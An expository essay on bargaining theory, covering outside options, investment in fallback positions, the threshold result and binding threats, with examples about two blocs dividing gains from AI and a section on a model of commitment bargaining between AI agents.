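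Whether using a fallback ends the talks can depend more on the circumstances than on the asset. Rosenkranz and Schmitz describe Muthoo's treatment of a country that owes a debt to a foreign bank. Until the two agree on repayment, the country can consume what it produces or trade it abroad, and the bank can seize part of what it trades. Muthoo shows how to model these payoffs as either outside options or inside options. If trading meant giving up on a settlement, the country's income from trade would affect the terms only when it exceeded the country's default share. If the country can trade this year and negotiate again next year, every unit of that income improves its terms. In the same way, a bloc's payoff from deploying a model alone is an interim payoff if the bloc can still return to the table and an outside option if it can't.

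A capability's effect on the split depends partly on who decides when it is used. Muthoo stresses that taking an outside option is a strategic decision, not the result of a random event. So if the holder decides, the other side can work out whether leaving would make the holder better off. If chance or a third party decides, the capability brings a breakdown payoff, and only the fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of it counts. Manzini and Mariotti's *Going alone together* studies "joint" outside options, which the parties can take up only by mutual consent, as in arbitration and some divorce and inheritance procedures. Neither party can threaten to use a joint option on its own, so the threshold rule for ordinary outside options does not automatically apply.

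A capability that gives its holder no payoff, either during the talks or after them, can still move the split if it makes delay less harmful to its holder or more harmful to the other side. Suppose both blocs discount the gain at 5 per cent a year, and A then does something that raises B's rate to 7.5 per cent. A's share rises from 50 to 60, the same increase that an interim payoff worth 20 would have given it.

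A single AI programme may provide all three kinds of payoff. Suppose A's programme earns 1 unit a year during the talks, and would be worth 40 to A if the talks collapsed and 45 if A chose to leave. B has no such programme. If the breakdown rate λ and both discount rates are 5 per cent, refusing every offer for ever would be worth (1 + 0.05 × 40)/(0.05 + 0.05), or 30, to A. A's default share is that 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. Raising the 45 to 55 would not change A's share, but another half a unit of revenue a year would raise it to 67.5.

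## When it pays to invest in an outside option

A bloc that expects to bargain can invest beforehand in its outside option, for example by building its own programme, stockpiling chips or finding a second ally. If its default share is 50, improving the outside option adds nothing to its share until the option is worth more than 50, and each further unit then adds a full unit. Under the split-the-difference rule, each unit adds half a unit at any level.

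Suppose A's option is worth 20 and A can raise it to 45 at a cost of 5. A gets 50 from the deal either way, so it loses the 5. Now suppose the option is already worth 45 and A can raise it to 65. A's share rises from 50 to 65, a gain of 15 before cost, because the first 5 units of the improvement only bring the option up to the threshold of 50. Under the split-the-difference rule, the ranking is reversed, with gains before cost of 12.5 from the first investment and 10 from the second.

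A bloc with a weak outside option therefore has to spend a lot before it earns anything back. Suppose each unit of outside option costs 0.4 and B has no option. If A's option starts at 20, A has to raise it above 70 to profit, because at 70 it has spent 20 and gained 20. If A's option starts at 45, A only has to raise it above about 53. Under the split-the-difference rule, A should buy every unit at that price, since each returns 0.5. At a price of 0.6, A should buy none under that rule, but under the outside option principle it still profits if it starts at 45 and goes above 57.5.

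None of this spending adds to the 100 units. Whatever A gains comes out of B's share, so together they are worse off by the amount spent.

### Options of uncertain value

A bloc often has to invest in an outside option before it knows how good the option will be. Suppose both blocs learn the option's value before the talks begin. A then gets 50 or the value of its option, whichever is larger. If A makes the option one unit better in every case, its share rises by one unit when the option binds (is worth more than 50) and doesn't change otherwise. So the expected return on an extra unit is the probability that the option binds. If the option's value is spread evenly between 20 and 60, that probability is one quarter, and an extra unit is worth buying only if it costs less than about 0.25.

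A wider spread of possible values for the outside option can also raise A's average share. An option certain to be worth 40 adds nothing to A's share. One equally likely to be worth anything from 20 to 60 has the same average value but gives A an average share of 51.25, and one ranging from 0 to 80 gives it about 55.6. A bad result doesn't reduce A's share, because A still gets 50. A bloc with a weak alternative therefore does better to back a risky project than a safe one with the same average value.

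This works only if A learns the option's value before deciding whether to leave. Otherwise A has to compare a sure 50 with an average of 40, so it stays and the option has no effect. Cunyat describes a model by Ponsatí and Sákovics in which the value becomes known during the talks. Depending on how long that takes, the only equilibrium may be inefficient, or the parties may take their options before learning what they are worth.

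B also has to know what A's option is worth. If A claims that its option has improved and B can't check, B may ignore the claim. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) proves that, when the parties divide a fixed sum, any procedure that always produces an efficient outcome must give each party an expected payoff that doesn't depend on its own outside option. A secret improvement can therefore raise A's expected payoff only if the procedure sometimes produces an inefficient outcome.

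A party can also invest more because the other side doesn't know its outside option. *Investments as Signals of Outside Options* (Goldlücke 2011) models a seller who can improve a product made for one buyer. Only the seller knows how much of the product's value he could realize alone. The buyer sees the investment and then makes a single offer. The seller invests more than he would if the buyer knew his outside option, because he wants it to look strong. Sometimes the buyer wrongly takes this for a bluff and offers too little, and a worthwhile trade falls through.

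### How the other side responds

If B can see that A is about to invest, it may be cheaper for B to pay A not to. Suppose A can raise its option from 45 to 65 at a cost of 8. If B waits, it has to give A 65 and keeps 35, while A ends up with 57 after costs. If B offers 57 before A invests, A has no reason to refuse, and B keeps 43, which is 8 more because A's investment cost is avoided.

Aköz, Anbarcı and Rong (2018), in *Preemptive Offers versus Counter Offers with Investments in Fallback Positions*, analyse early offers using the example of a professor who can look for jobs at other universities. Her university can match whatever she finds, or raise her pay before she starts to look. When it knows her prospects, the right early offer is efficient, and the university keeps everything saved by avoiding the search. When it doesn't know them, an early offer that satisfies a professor with strong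 prospects overpays one with weak prospects, so the university prefers to wait and match if looking for a job takes little time or money.

In the paper's main version, the university makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the professor's default share is zero and any improvement in the outside option raises it. An early payment also works only if it makes the terms final. Otherwise A could take the 57, build up its option anyway and then reopen the terms, and B would have paid for nothing.

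Investing in an outside option may also reduce the other side's goodwill. *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior* (Morita and Servátka, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which a seller could pay 10 for an outside option worth 25, 35 or 65, and a buyer then made one offer for dividing 100. A selfish buyer would offer exactly the value of the option, or nothing if the seller had none, so the investment should have been profitable at all three levels. Buyers offered more than the option was worth, but this premium shrank as the option's value rose. They also made offers to sellers who had not invested. In their analysis of the first experiment, Morita and Servátka (2014) found that investing in the relatively low-value options left sellers worse off on average. In effect, these sellers already had a default share above zero, which was what a well-disposed buyer would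 have offered them without the investment.

Resentment does not fully explain why the premium shrank. In a second experiment, the premium also fell as the option grew when a computer assigned the option at random. By comparing these cases with those where the seller had chosen to invest, Morita and Servátka concluded that buyers saw the investment as opportunistic when the option was worth 65 but not when it was worth 25 or 35. They add that the effect could be weaker among managers who act for a firm, and the same may be true of negotiators who act for a government.

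### When both sides invest

If each bloc raises its option to 48, neither option binds, the split stays at 50–50, and both blocs have wasted their investment. If each raises its option to 55, the options total more than 100, so there is no deal.

The second case can arise even if neither bloc would have invested on its own. Suppose each bloc has an option worth 40 and can raise it to 55 at a cost of 8.

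| Who invests | A's payoff after costs | B's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | 47 | 45 |
| Only B | 45 | 47 |
| Both | 47 | 47 |

If A expects B to hold back, A does best to hold back too, since 50 is more than 47. If A expects B to invest, A gets 45 by holding back and 47 by investing. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both invest, and each bloc gets 3 units less in the second. A promise not to invest would need no enforcement here if each bloc believed the other. The table assumes that both outside options can be worth 55 at the same time. If each were worth that much only while the other bloc did not pursue its own, for instance because both depended on winning the same customers, the blocs would lose more.

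Under the split-the-difference rule, if each unit costs 0.4, each bloc gains by adding to its option no matter what the other does. If both start at 20, they continue until each option reaches 50. They then split the gain evenly, as they would have at the start, but each has spent 12.

Aköz and colleagues describe an earlier study of such races by Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in which both sides buy "guns" that improve what they would get without a deal but add nothing to the total gain. The three economists compared several rules for dividing the gain and found that two equal parties both did best under the rule that gave threats the least weight. The outside option principle gives threats no weight while both options stay below the threshold, so it discourages a modest build-up, but it can reward a large one.

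### Adding to the total gain

A bloc can also spend money to increase the total gain. Its return then depends on which outside option, if any, binds when the two sides divide the gain.

| Whose outside option binds | A's return on a unit added to its own option | A's return on a unit added to the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | ½ |
| A's | 1 | 0 |
| B's | 0 | 1 |
| Split-the-difference rule | ½ | ½ |

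When neither option binds, A pays the whole cost of improving the joint project but gets only half of the benefit, so it turns down some worthwhile improvements. Economists call this the hold-up problem. When A's own option binds, A gets no benefit from a larger total, because B only has to match the option. When B's option binds, B gets a fixed amount and A keeps the rest, so A has exactly the right incentive to improve the project.

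The table also implies different advice about who should own the assets used in a joint project. The usual advice comes from the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1986 and Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. They assumed that partners can't write a binding contract about investments, because no court could check whether a partner had made them. The partners therefore bargain over the proceeds afterwards, and what each could earn alone depends on who owns the assets. Grossman, Hart and Moore divided the proceeds by the split-the-difference rule. Owning the assets raises what a partner's investment would earn outside the partnership, and the partner's share rises by half of that increase. So the partner whose investment matters most should own the assets.

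Hart and Moore's example is a chef and a skipper who offer a luxury cruise together. *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm* (De Meza and Lockwood, 2003) works through it with numbers. The skipper can study charts to plan a better route, at a personal cost of 11, which raises the revenue of the cruise from 80 to 100. If he owns the yacht and sails without the chef, he earns 60 if he has studied the charts and 50 if he hasn't, and the chef earns 20 elsewhere. If the chef owns the yacht, she earns 50 without him, and he earns 20 whether or not he has studied the charts.

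Under the split-the-difference rule, a skipper who owns the yacht gets 70 if he does the work and 55 if he doesn't. The difference of 15 is more than the cost of 11, so he does it. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper gets 35 if he does the work and 25 if he doesn't. The difference of 10 is less than the cost, so he doesn't do it. The skipper should therefore own the yacht.

Suppose that leaving ends the talks for good. If the skipper owns the yacht, his option binds in both cases, so he gets 60 with the work and 50 without it, and he doesn't do it. If the chef owns it, she gets 50 in both cases. The skipper gets the rest, which is 50 with the work and 30 without it, so he does the work. With these numbers, the chef should own the yacht.

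De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, had already found several such reversals. Sometimes a person with an important investment decision should not own the assets he works with, two independent assets should have the same owner, or two assets that are useless without each other should have different owners. The original conclusions hold if the managers can keep earning from other jobs while they bargain. Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, also found that losing an asset may strengthen the former owner's incentive to invest, and traced the difference from the earlier theory to the roles of threat points and outside options.

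Ownership can still motivate investment when leaving ends the talks. An owner whose outside option binds gets the full return his investment would earn outside the partnership, instead of half the return it earns inside. De Meza and Lockwood show that he therefore invests more if the outside return is greater than half the inside return. He may also invest more if his option was already binding before he got the asset.

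In their 2003 paper, they thought it implausible that ownership should normally discourage investment. They argued that the example had left out the part of an investment that often stays with the asset. Suppose the skipper also has the keel altered so that the yacht can enter more ports. His total cost rises to 16, and the yacht becomes worth 10 more to whoever owns it if the partners separate. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper's work raises her outside option from 50 to 60, and he gets 40 instead of 30. That gain of 10 doesn't cover his cost. If he owns the yacht, the work raises his own outside option from 50 to 70, and the gain of 20 does cover it. He therefore invests only as the owner, which matches Grossman, Hart and Moore's conclusion.

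| Who owns the yacht | Skipper's gain from investing, split-the-difference rule (cost 11) | Gain under the outside option principle (cost 11) | Gain under the principle if he also alters the keel (cost 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Chef | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The same spillover matters to a bloc that contributes research to a joint programme. If its partner could keep the results after leaving, and the partner's outside option binds, the bloc has to give the partner part of what its own research adds.

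### Experiments and contracts

Laboratory experiments support the direction of these predictions better than their size. Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001) tested a simplified version of Hart's theory. If the payoffs without trade are threat points, raising the investor's own payoff should leave investment unchanged. If they are outside options, investment may fall, because an investor whose option binds no longer gains from a larger total. Subjects' investments followed this pattern in relative terms but were higher than predicted on average. Their partners treated a high investment as fair behaviour that deserved a reward, and the investors anticipated this response.

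*Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2003) reports an experiment in which a binding outside option for the party that doesn't invest only partly solved the hold-up problem. Investment fell short of the efficient level when that option was binding, and hold-up was less of a problem than the theory predicts when it was not.

Contracts can also protect an investor, as long as the other party can't get around them. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), language models play a customer and a supplier, who can spend $8,000 on an adaptation for that customer. Without a contract, the customer can offer $1,000 once the supplier has spent the money, and the supplier is better off accepting than getting nothing. A contract that lets the customer buy at $15,000 or not at all solves this, and the supplier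 invested in every game. In an earlier experiment with people, 50 out of 55 invested. If the customer may let the contract lapse and name its own price, the protection disappears in theory. Under that kind of contract, the AI supplier never invested, although 43 out of 64 people did.

*A mechanism-design approach to property rights* (Dworczak and Muir, 2023) studies how to design property rights. A designer gives an investor a menu of rights, which determine the investor's outside options when another party later proposes terms of trade.

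### Investments that weaken one's own option

Cooperation can reduce what a party would get by leaving. When two countries open their markets to each other, each builds export plants that are useless if the other closes its markets, and an ally that specializes in one kind of weapon can't defend itself alone. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, calls cooperation "deep" when it requires large adjustments that are hard to reverse, and "shallow" when the adjustments are smaller. After deep cooperation has begun, the state that has kept the better alternative can demand new terms.

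Under the outside option principle, a party has reason to fear that deeper cooperation will weaken its outside option only if that option was binding or would have become so. Suppose shallow cooperation is worth 80 in total and deep cooperation 100. A's outside option is 60 under shallow cooperation and falls to 30 under deep cooperation, while B's is 10 throughout. Under shallow cooperation A's option binds, so A gets 60 and B gets 20. Under deep cooperation neither option binds, so each gets 50. A would lose 10 by moving to deep cooperation even though the total grows by 20, so it refuses unless B pays it at least 10 in advance. B can afford this because it gains 30. If A's option had been 30 from the start, A would have moved from 40 to 50 and needed no payment.

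The payment becomes a problem when B can't observe how much A's option will fall. If the option would in fact stay at 60, A would still get 60 under deep cooperation, but it could claim to be vulnerable and ask for the 10 anyway. Urpelainen shows that both sides face this temptation, because a state that is not vulnerable can receive compensation or avoid paying it by claiming that it is. Giving states a forum to talk therefore doesn't by itself produce deep cooperation between a vulnerable state and one that is not, even when the gains would easily cover the compensation.

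In principle, a vulnerable state could prove its position by doing something that is easy for it but would be hard for other states. Urpelainen doubts that such actions are common, since less vulnerable states generally find it easier to adjust. States could also prevent members from reopening the terms by letting an international organization make the adjustments, but this works only where they can hand over the policy completely. More often, they keep the cooperation shallow.

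Canadian opponents of the 1988 free trade agreement with the United States worried that once Canadian industry had adjusted, Washington could extract concessions by threatening to cancel the agreement. Canada still made most of the concessions in the negotiations. Urpelainen notes that this fits his result that the more vulnerable state sometimes compensates the less vulnerable one.

France had the opposite worry when it discussed a joint fighter aircraft with West Germany between 1983 and 1985. It expected the project to strengthen the German aircraft industry enough for West Germany to later build and export fighters alone. France would not accept an equal partnership without a substantial side payment, and the two governments failed to agree.

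The fear of weakening their own position may be less of a deterrent to people investing than the theory implies. Morita and Servátka describe an experiment by Oosterbeek, Sonnemans and van Velzen (2003), modelled on marriage, in which a spouse can invest in skills that are useful only within the couple. The investment raises the couple's total payoff but lowers the investor's outside option. Some subjects invested too little, but less often than game theory predicts.

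## Conditions under which the threshold result fails

A bloc might stop improving its outside option at 45 because only an option above 50 would raise its share. This reasoning relies on the rules of the game with exit, in which a party can leave only after refusing an offer, each side knows what the other would get by leaving, and neither can commit to a threat or harm the other while they talk. If any of these conditions fails, an option of 45 may start to matter, and sometimes it hurts the bloc that holds it.

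### Leaving after the other side refuses

Because B can leave only after refusing A's offer, A always has the chance to match B's option. Binmore and colleagues report that Shaked changed this rule in 1987 to let a party leave after the other side refused its offer. He was thinking of "high tech" markets, where traders close binding deals quickly over the telephone. A trader there can make a final offer and hang up if it is refused. *Opting out* (2004) calls the face-to-face case a bazaar.

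Cunyat sets out a version that Shaked published in 1994. Only B can leave, and only after A refuses B's offer. If B leaves, A gets nothing. Suppose B's outside option is 60 and δ is 0.9. On its turn to propose, B demands all 100 units and threatens to leave if A refuses. If A believes the threat, A can do no better than accept. B would then get 100 in the second round, which is worth 90 in the first, so A has to offer B 90 at the start.

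Whether B would leave depends on what it expects from staying. If B expects A to offer 90 in the next round, staying is worth 81 and B would not leave for 60. If B expects an offer of only 66.7, staying is worth 60, the same as leaving. The threat is therefore credible as long as both sides expect A to ignore B's later threats once B has failed to carry one out. The model does not determine what they expect, so any share for B between 66.7 and 90 can be an equilibrium.

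The next table gives B's share under three exit rules when A proposes first, δ is 0.9 and A has no outside option. The last column uses a result by Ponsatí and Sákovics, which Cunyat also describes.

| B's outside option | B can leave only after refusing A's offer | B can leave only after A refuses B's offer | Both can leave after any refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 0 to 90 |
| 20 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 20 to 90 |
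| 45 | 47.4 | 50 to 90 | 45 to 90 |
| 60 | 60 | 66.7 to 90 | 60 to 90 |
| 85 | 85 | 90 | 85 to 90 |

The middle column still has a threshold, δ²/(1 + δ), or 42.6 units, which approaches 50 as the rounds get shorter. An option below the threshold still has no effect, but one above it can bring its holder far more than the option is worth.

The last column has no threshold. Ponsati and Sakovics (1998), in *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, showed that if both parties can leave after any refusal and would get nothing by leaving, there is a continuous range of equilibria, some with long delays. A threat to leave for nothing can be credible. Suppose A makes a final demand today and expects that, if it stays after a refusal, B will make one tomorrow that leaves A with nothing. A then loses nothing by leaving today, so its demand is credible. B can reason the same way when its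 turn comes.

With the outside options used earlier, 30 for A and 10 for B, A's share can be anything from 37 to 90 at δ = 0.9, and anything from 30 to 90 when rounds are very short. An option below the default share therefore matters again, because it raises the least its holder can get, but it doesn't determine where in the range the parties settle. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* finds the same for a worker with a better outside offer who can leave after any refusal. If both sides are patient enough, any wage from the outside offer up to the whole net surplus is possible, and sometimes the worker leaves.

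The threshold result can also fail when the parties are not always free to leave. Ponsati and Sákovics (2001), in *Randomly available outside options in bargaining*, let the chance to leave arise at random after a refusal. Options of intermediate value again produce many equilibria. With more valuable options, the parties may delay because each hopes for a chance to leave, and this delay is efficient.

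The rule that fits two blocs depends mostly on how fast one can leave the negotiation. A government that announces a final offer can't easily stop the other side from replying, and if the alternative takes months to arrange, the other side has plenty of time to make a better offer. The high-tech rule fits better if a bloc can leave irreversibly within hours, for example by releasing a model or using force.

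### Exits that pay the other side

In the cases so far, B has got no more when A left than it could have got by leaving itself. Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, studies a case where only one party can leave, but leaving gives both a payoff. Suppose A could end the talks by publishing its model, which would be worth 30 to A and 65 to B. A can do this after any refusal, the proposer in each round is chosen at random, and δ is 0.9.

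If A expects to get 50 from the talks, waiting a round is worth 45, so A doesn't publish and the blocs split the gain evenly. If A expects only 32.5, waiting is worth 29.3, so A publishes after any refusal. B can then get 65 by refusing. Any agreement must therefore give B at least 65 and A at least 30, and the blocs split the other 5 units evenly, which gives A the 32.5 it expected. Both outcomes are equilibria, and there is a third in which A gets 33.3. A can therefore get much less than the 50 it would get if it couldn't publish.

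This happens only when leaving wastes very little. If A would get 30 by leaving, the two sides' payoffs from leaving have to add up to at least about 93 at δ = 0.9, and to more than 99 at δ = 0.99. Watson thinks this is common in contract renegotiation, where one party can carry out the existing contract.

In his example, an inventor can make a costly investment that raises a product's value to a manufacturer from 2 to 10. Without a contract they split the value equally, so the inventor gains 4 by investing. Suppose instead that they sign a contract requiring the manufacturer to pay 9 if it launches the product. If the product is good, one equilibrium is for the manufacturer to launch, which gives the inventor 9 and the manufacturer 1. If the product is poor, the manufacturer would lose 7 by launching, so they renegotiate and get 1 each. The inventor now gains 8 by investing, the full value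 the investment adds.

The value of leaving may also depend on what the parties have already offered. Cunyat describes a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel in which either party can call in an arbitrator. The arbitrator gives each party the best offer it has received plus half of whatever nobody has offered, and both pay a cost. If the cost is 5 units each and nobody has made an offer, arbitration gives each bloc 45. That is less than either bloc would expect from a deal, so under the threshold result the option of arbitration should not affect the deal.

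But if A offers B the usual 47.4, B refuses, because it can then go to arbitration and get the 47.4 plus half of the remaining 52.6, minus 5, or 68.7. Each side holds back because any concession would improve the other's outside option. They begin with offers that neither takes seriously and agree late, or one of them goes to arbitration at once if that wastes less than the delay would. An outside option that starts below the default share changes the outcome here because a serious offer from A raises it above that share.

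### Stubborn bargainers

The basic game assumes that each bloc knows the other is rational. Suppose instead that each thinks the other may be a stubborn type that demands 60 and will never accept less. A rational bloc can then pretend to be stubborn. If both do, each can give in and get 40, or wait and get 60 if the other gives in. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, waiting a year reduces the value of that 40 by about 2. Because winning would bring 20 more, waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least about a 10 per cent chance of giving in each year. So the blocs may hold out for years, and each can expect only 40 from a gain they could have split 50 each.

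Outside options can prevent this. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) shows that if each party would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, there is a unique equilibrium, in which each party reveals that it is rational as soon as possible. In the example, if A's outside option is 45, A would leave a stubborn B rather than accept 40, so a rational B that pretended to be stubborn would only drive A away.

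An option of 45 is therefore useful to A even though it is below A's default share. It protects the even split against a bluff, but it doesn't bring A more than that. To protect the split, the option must exceed what the stubborn demand leaves over, which is 40 here and would be 20 if stubborn parties demanded 80. Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion for cases where only one party has an option or where the options may become available only later.

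Their result depends on its assumptions about stubborn parties. In Sanktjohanser's *Optimally stubborn*, stubborn parties choose their demand at the start and can't change it afterwards. Any feasible payoff can then arise in equilibrium when such parties are rare. When they are common, the bargainers either agree at once or wait a long time.

An outside option that is not worth taking in one negotiation may also be worth taking for its effect on later ones. For example, suppose a company settles claims with one customer after another, and a trial costs it more than a settlement. If it faced only one customer, that customer would not believe its threat to go to court. In *Gambling Reputation*, a party that bargains with a sequence of others repeatedly uses an inefficient outside option until its reputation is strong enough for later opponents to give way. The threat is credible because carrying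 it out improves the party's terms in later negotiations. The same reasoning applies to a bloc that expects to negotiate with many smaller states, but not to two blocs that bargain once over everything.

### When an option hurts its holder

Private information can also make a weak option harmful. Suppose a seller names a price each round to a buyer whose valuation she doesn't know. If the buyer refuses, she learns that the valuation is probably low and wants to cut the price. The buyer expects the cut and waits for it. Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that such a seller would charge close to the lowest price from the start, because she can't promise to keep the price up.

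*Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* (Board and Pycia, 2014) models a buyer who can take an outside option in any round. In the unique equilibrium, the seller charges the monopoly price in every round. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the good costs the seller nothing, and every buyer has an option worth 1. The price is then 49.5, whereas it would be close to zero without the option.

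So small an option has this effect because it stops buyers from waiting for a lower price, which was the source of their strength. The seller will never cut the price further than she must to attract the waiting buyer who would gain least from buying. That buyer can therefore get a payoff of at most 1 by waiting, one round later, and so leaves to get 1 today. The same argument then applies to the buyer with the next lowest gain, and so on until nobody waits. Since nobody is left after the first round, the seller never has a reason to cut the price.

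This argument fails if some buyers have no outside option, since they lose nothing by staying. It also changes if there is a small chance that either side is committed to a fixed price, as in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning 2022, published in *Econometrica* in 2026). As that chance approaches zero, the outcome is roughly what it would be if the seller could make one final offer, at a price below the larger of the lowest outside option and half the lowest valuation. If the lowest valuation is 60, a lowest outside option of 20 gives a limit of 30, and one of 40 gives a limit of 40.

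Real sellers seem to keep prices up. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) reports a test that decisively rejected Coase's conjecture, and neither rising costs nor a limited number of buyers could explain the result. Two explanations remained: Board and Pycia's outside option model, and sellers' ability to commit to not lowering their prices. The writer prefers commitment and the co-author prefers the outside option, so the test is not yet evidence for either.

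An outside option can harm a seller too. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* starts from a situation where a buyer with a low valuation proves it by responding slowly. Suppose a buyer values a good at either 100 or 60, and a seller who knew the valuation would charge half of it, 50 or 30. A buyer who stays silent for long enough can get the price of 30. To deter high-valuation buyers from doing the same, the delay must reduce the value of the deal by about 29 per cent. A high-valuation buyer then gains 50 by paying at once and also 50 (0.71 × 70) by waiting, so she has no reason to wait.

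Now suppose the seller can sell on the spot market for 25. She infers from a slow response that the buyer has a low valuation, but a price of 30 after that delay is worth only 21.4 to her, so she sells on the spot market instead. The longest delay she would accept destroys about 17 per cent of the value, which is too little to deter high-valuation buyers, who would gain 58 by waiting. In Wickelgren's model they therefore no longer always accept the first offer, and the seller is worse off than if she could not leave. This happens even though 25 is less than the 30 she would get from a low-valuation buyer who could prove his valuation at once.

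### Binding threats

In all of these cases, a party carries out a threat only if it wants to when the time comes. Nash dropped this condition in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each party first commits to a threat. Both then make demands, and if these add up to more than the total gain, they must carry out their threats. In equilibrium they agree on the terms given by the split-the-difference rule, with the payoffs from the two threats as the status quo.

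If A's threat and B's threat together would leave the blocs with dA and dB, A's share is

50 + ½(dA − dB).

A's share depends only on the difference between the two sides' payoffs if talks fail, so A picks the threat that would leave it furthest ahead of B. Suppose B has no threat to make, and A can threaten either to develop AI alone, which would leave A with 30 and B with 10, or to sabotage B's programme, which would leave A with −10 and B with −50. Developing alone would be better for A if talks failed, but threatening it gives A a share of 60, while threatening sabotage gives A 70.

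This reverses the earlier result that A's share stays at about half even if A would get 30 by leaving and B would lose 80. If A is bound to leave unless they agree, A gets 50 + ½(30 + 80), or 105. B gives up the whole gain and 5 more units, because losing 5 is better than losing 80. A binding commitment therefore makes every outside option affect the shares, however weak it is, along with any harm that leaving would do. The threshold only rules out threats that a party wouldn't want to carry out, and a bound party has to carry them out anyway.

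If A alone can bind itself, and commits to refusing less than a certain share, A's own outside option hardly matters, but B's limits what A can demand. If they are dividing 100 and B could get 10 by leaving, A can demand at most 90.

Nash assumed that something would force the parties to keep their word. Muthoo's model of 1996 relaxes this. Each party announces a demand and can back down from it later, at a cost proportional to how far it backs down. A politician who has promised voters a certain result is in this position. Let kA and kB be the cost to each bloc of backing down by one unit, on top of the unit itself. A's share is then

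(1 + kA)/(2 + kA + kB).

If A loses an extra half unit for each unit it concedes and B loses nothing extra, A gets 60 and B gets 40. Suppose their demands exceed the gain by one unit, so one of them must concede it. A would lose 1.5 of its 60 units and B would lose 1 of its 40. Each would lose 2.5 per cent of its share, so neither is more willing to concede than the other. At 50–50, A would lose 3 per cent and B only 2, so B would concede.

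A bloc therefore gains from anything that would leave it worse off if it retreated. Its outside option still affects the split only above a threshold, but the threshold depends on each bloc's losses from retreating. With these losses, A needs an option worth more than 60, and B needs one worth more than 40.

The blocs avoid conflict in this model because each knows how costly it would be for the other to back down. If they don't know, conflict can occur. In Dutta, *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, the parties make their demands before they learn the cost of backing down. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer, and if both stick to incompatible demands, there is no agreement.

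Suppose both blocs have demanded 60, so that giving in brings 40 minus the cost of backing down, and that this cost is equally likely to turn out anywhere between 0 and 50. A bloc with no outside option that expects the other to hold firm gives in if the cost is below 40, so it holds firm one time in five. If A can get 30 when the talks fail, it gives in only if the cost is below 10, so it holds firm four times in five. The option affects A's choice even though 30 is far below its default share of 50, because A compares it with 40 minus the cost of backing down. The option also makes deadlock more likely, raising the chance that both blocs would hold firm against a firm opponent from 4 to 16 per cent.

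### Commitments between AI agents

Politicians and companies can usually get out of a commitment. AI agents may have fewer ways out, because developers could train a commitment into a model and let others inspect it. In June 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems, published a model of bargaining between such agents, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*.

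Two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Before they bargain, each commits to a program, a procedure that decides what to do based on information about the other agent's program. Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would eventually accept that, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. Once both know which program the other has committed to, each program reports a demand and a policy to follow if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they are incompatible, as when Alice demands 50 per cent and Bob demands 70, each agent follows its policy.

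DiGiovanni assumes that the agents have no private information and make only fully credible commitments. "Outside option" is also broader in this model than it has been so far, since it includes starting a conflict as well as leaving the resource alone. These assumptions make the model similar to Nash's threat game. An agent that has credibly committed to fight will do so even if fighting is against its interest at that point, so its threat isn't necessarily idle when fighting is worth less to it than the default share. Even an outside option with negative value to its holder can affect the terms.

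Unlike Nash's model, DiGiovanni's doesn't predict the terms. Nash could work out the shares because both parties choose their threats at the same time and correctly foresee the outcome. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents maximize expected utility, commit at the same time, or hold accurate beliefs beforehand about each other's commitments. He therefore doesn't expect them to reach a Nash equilibrium. Alice and Bob may each lock in a high demand because each expected the other to give way.

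Timing then matters, because an agent can commit early to influence the other or wait until it knows more. It can also commit partially, for example by handing the remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or cut itself off from news of the other's commitments. Suppose Alice plans to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. If Bob commits to a high demand in the meantime, she may have to give in. If he knows that she won't hear of his commitment, he has less reason to make it. Cutting herself off is risky, though, because Bob may do the same.

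Full credibility is a strong assumption. DiGiovanni expects real agents to have private information and less than fully credible commitments, but doubts that this would much change which measures against conflict are most promising. It could, however, greatly change how the gain is divided. If Bob thinks there is only an even chance that Alice is bound to fight, her threat may no longer be enough to make him accept her demand. If he refuses and she is bound, they fight.

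### Harm during the talks

A party that can't bind itself may still be able to hurt the other side while they talk. The earlier example, in which sanctions raised A's share from 50 to 53, assumed that A would keep them up until there was a deal. If A can drop them at any time, the split depends on what B expects A to do.

Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer studied this problem in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (1991). A union and a firm bargain over a new wage while the old contract remains in force. In each round without agreement, the union either works at the old wage or strikes, and during a strike neither side earns anything. Suppose a day's work is worth 100, the old wage is 40, and both sides are very patient.

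If nobody expects the union to strike, the firm can go on paying 40 and has no reason to raise the wage. A strike would then cost the union 40 a day and change nothing, so 40 is an equilibrium. Now suppose the firm expects a strike whenever it refuses the union's offer, but not when the union refuses the firm's. The firm then loses its 60 a day by refusing, while the union can refuse and still earn 40 a day. The formula for interim payoffs then gives a wage of 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70.

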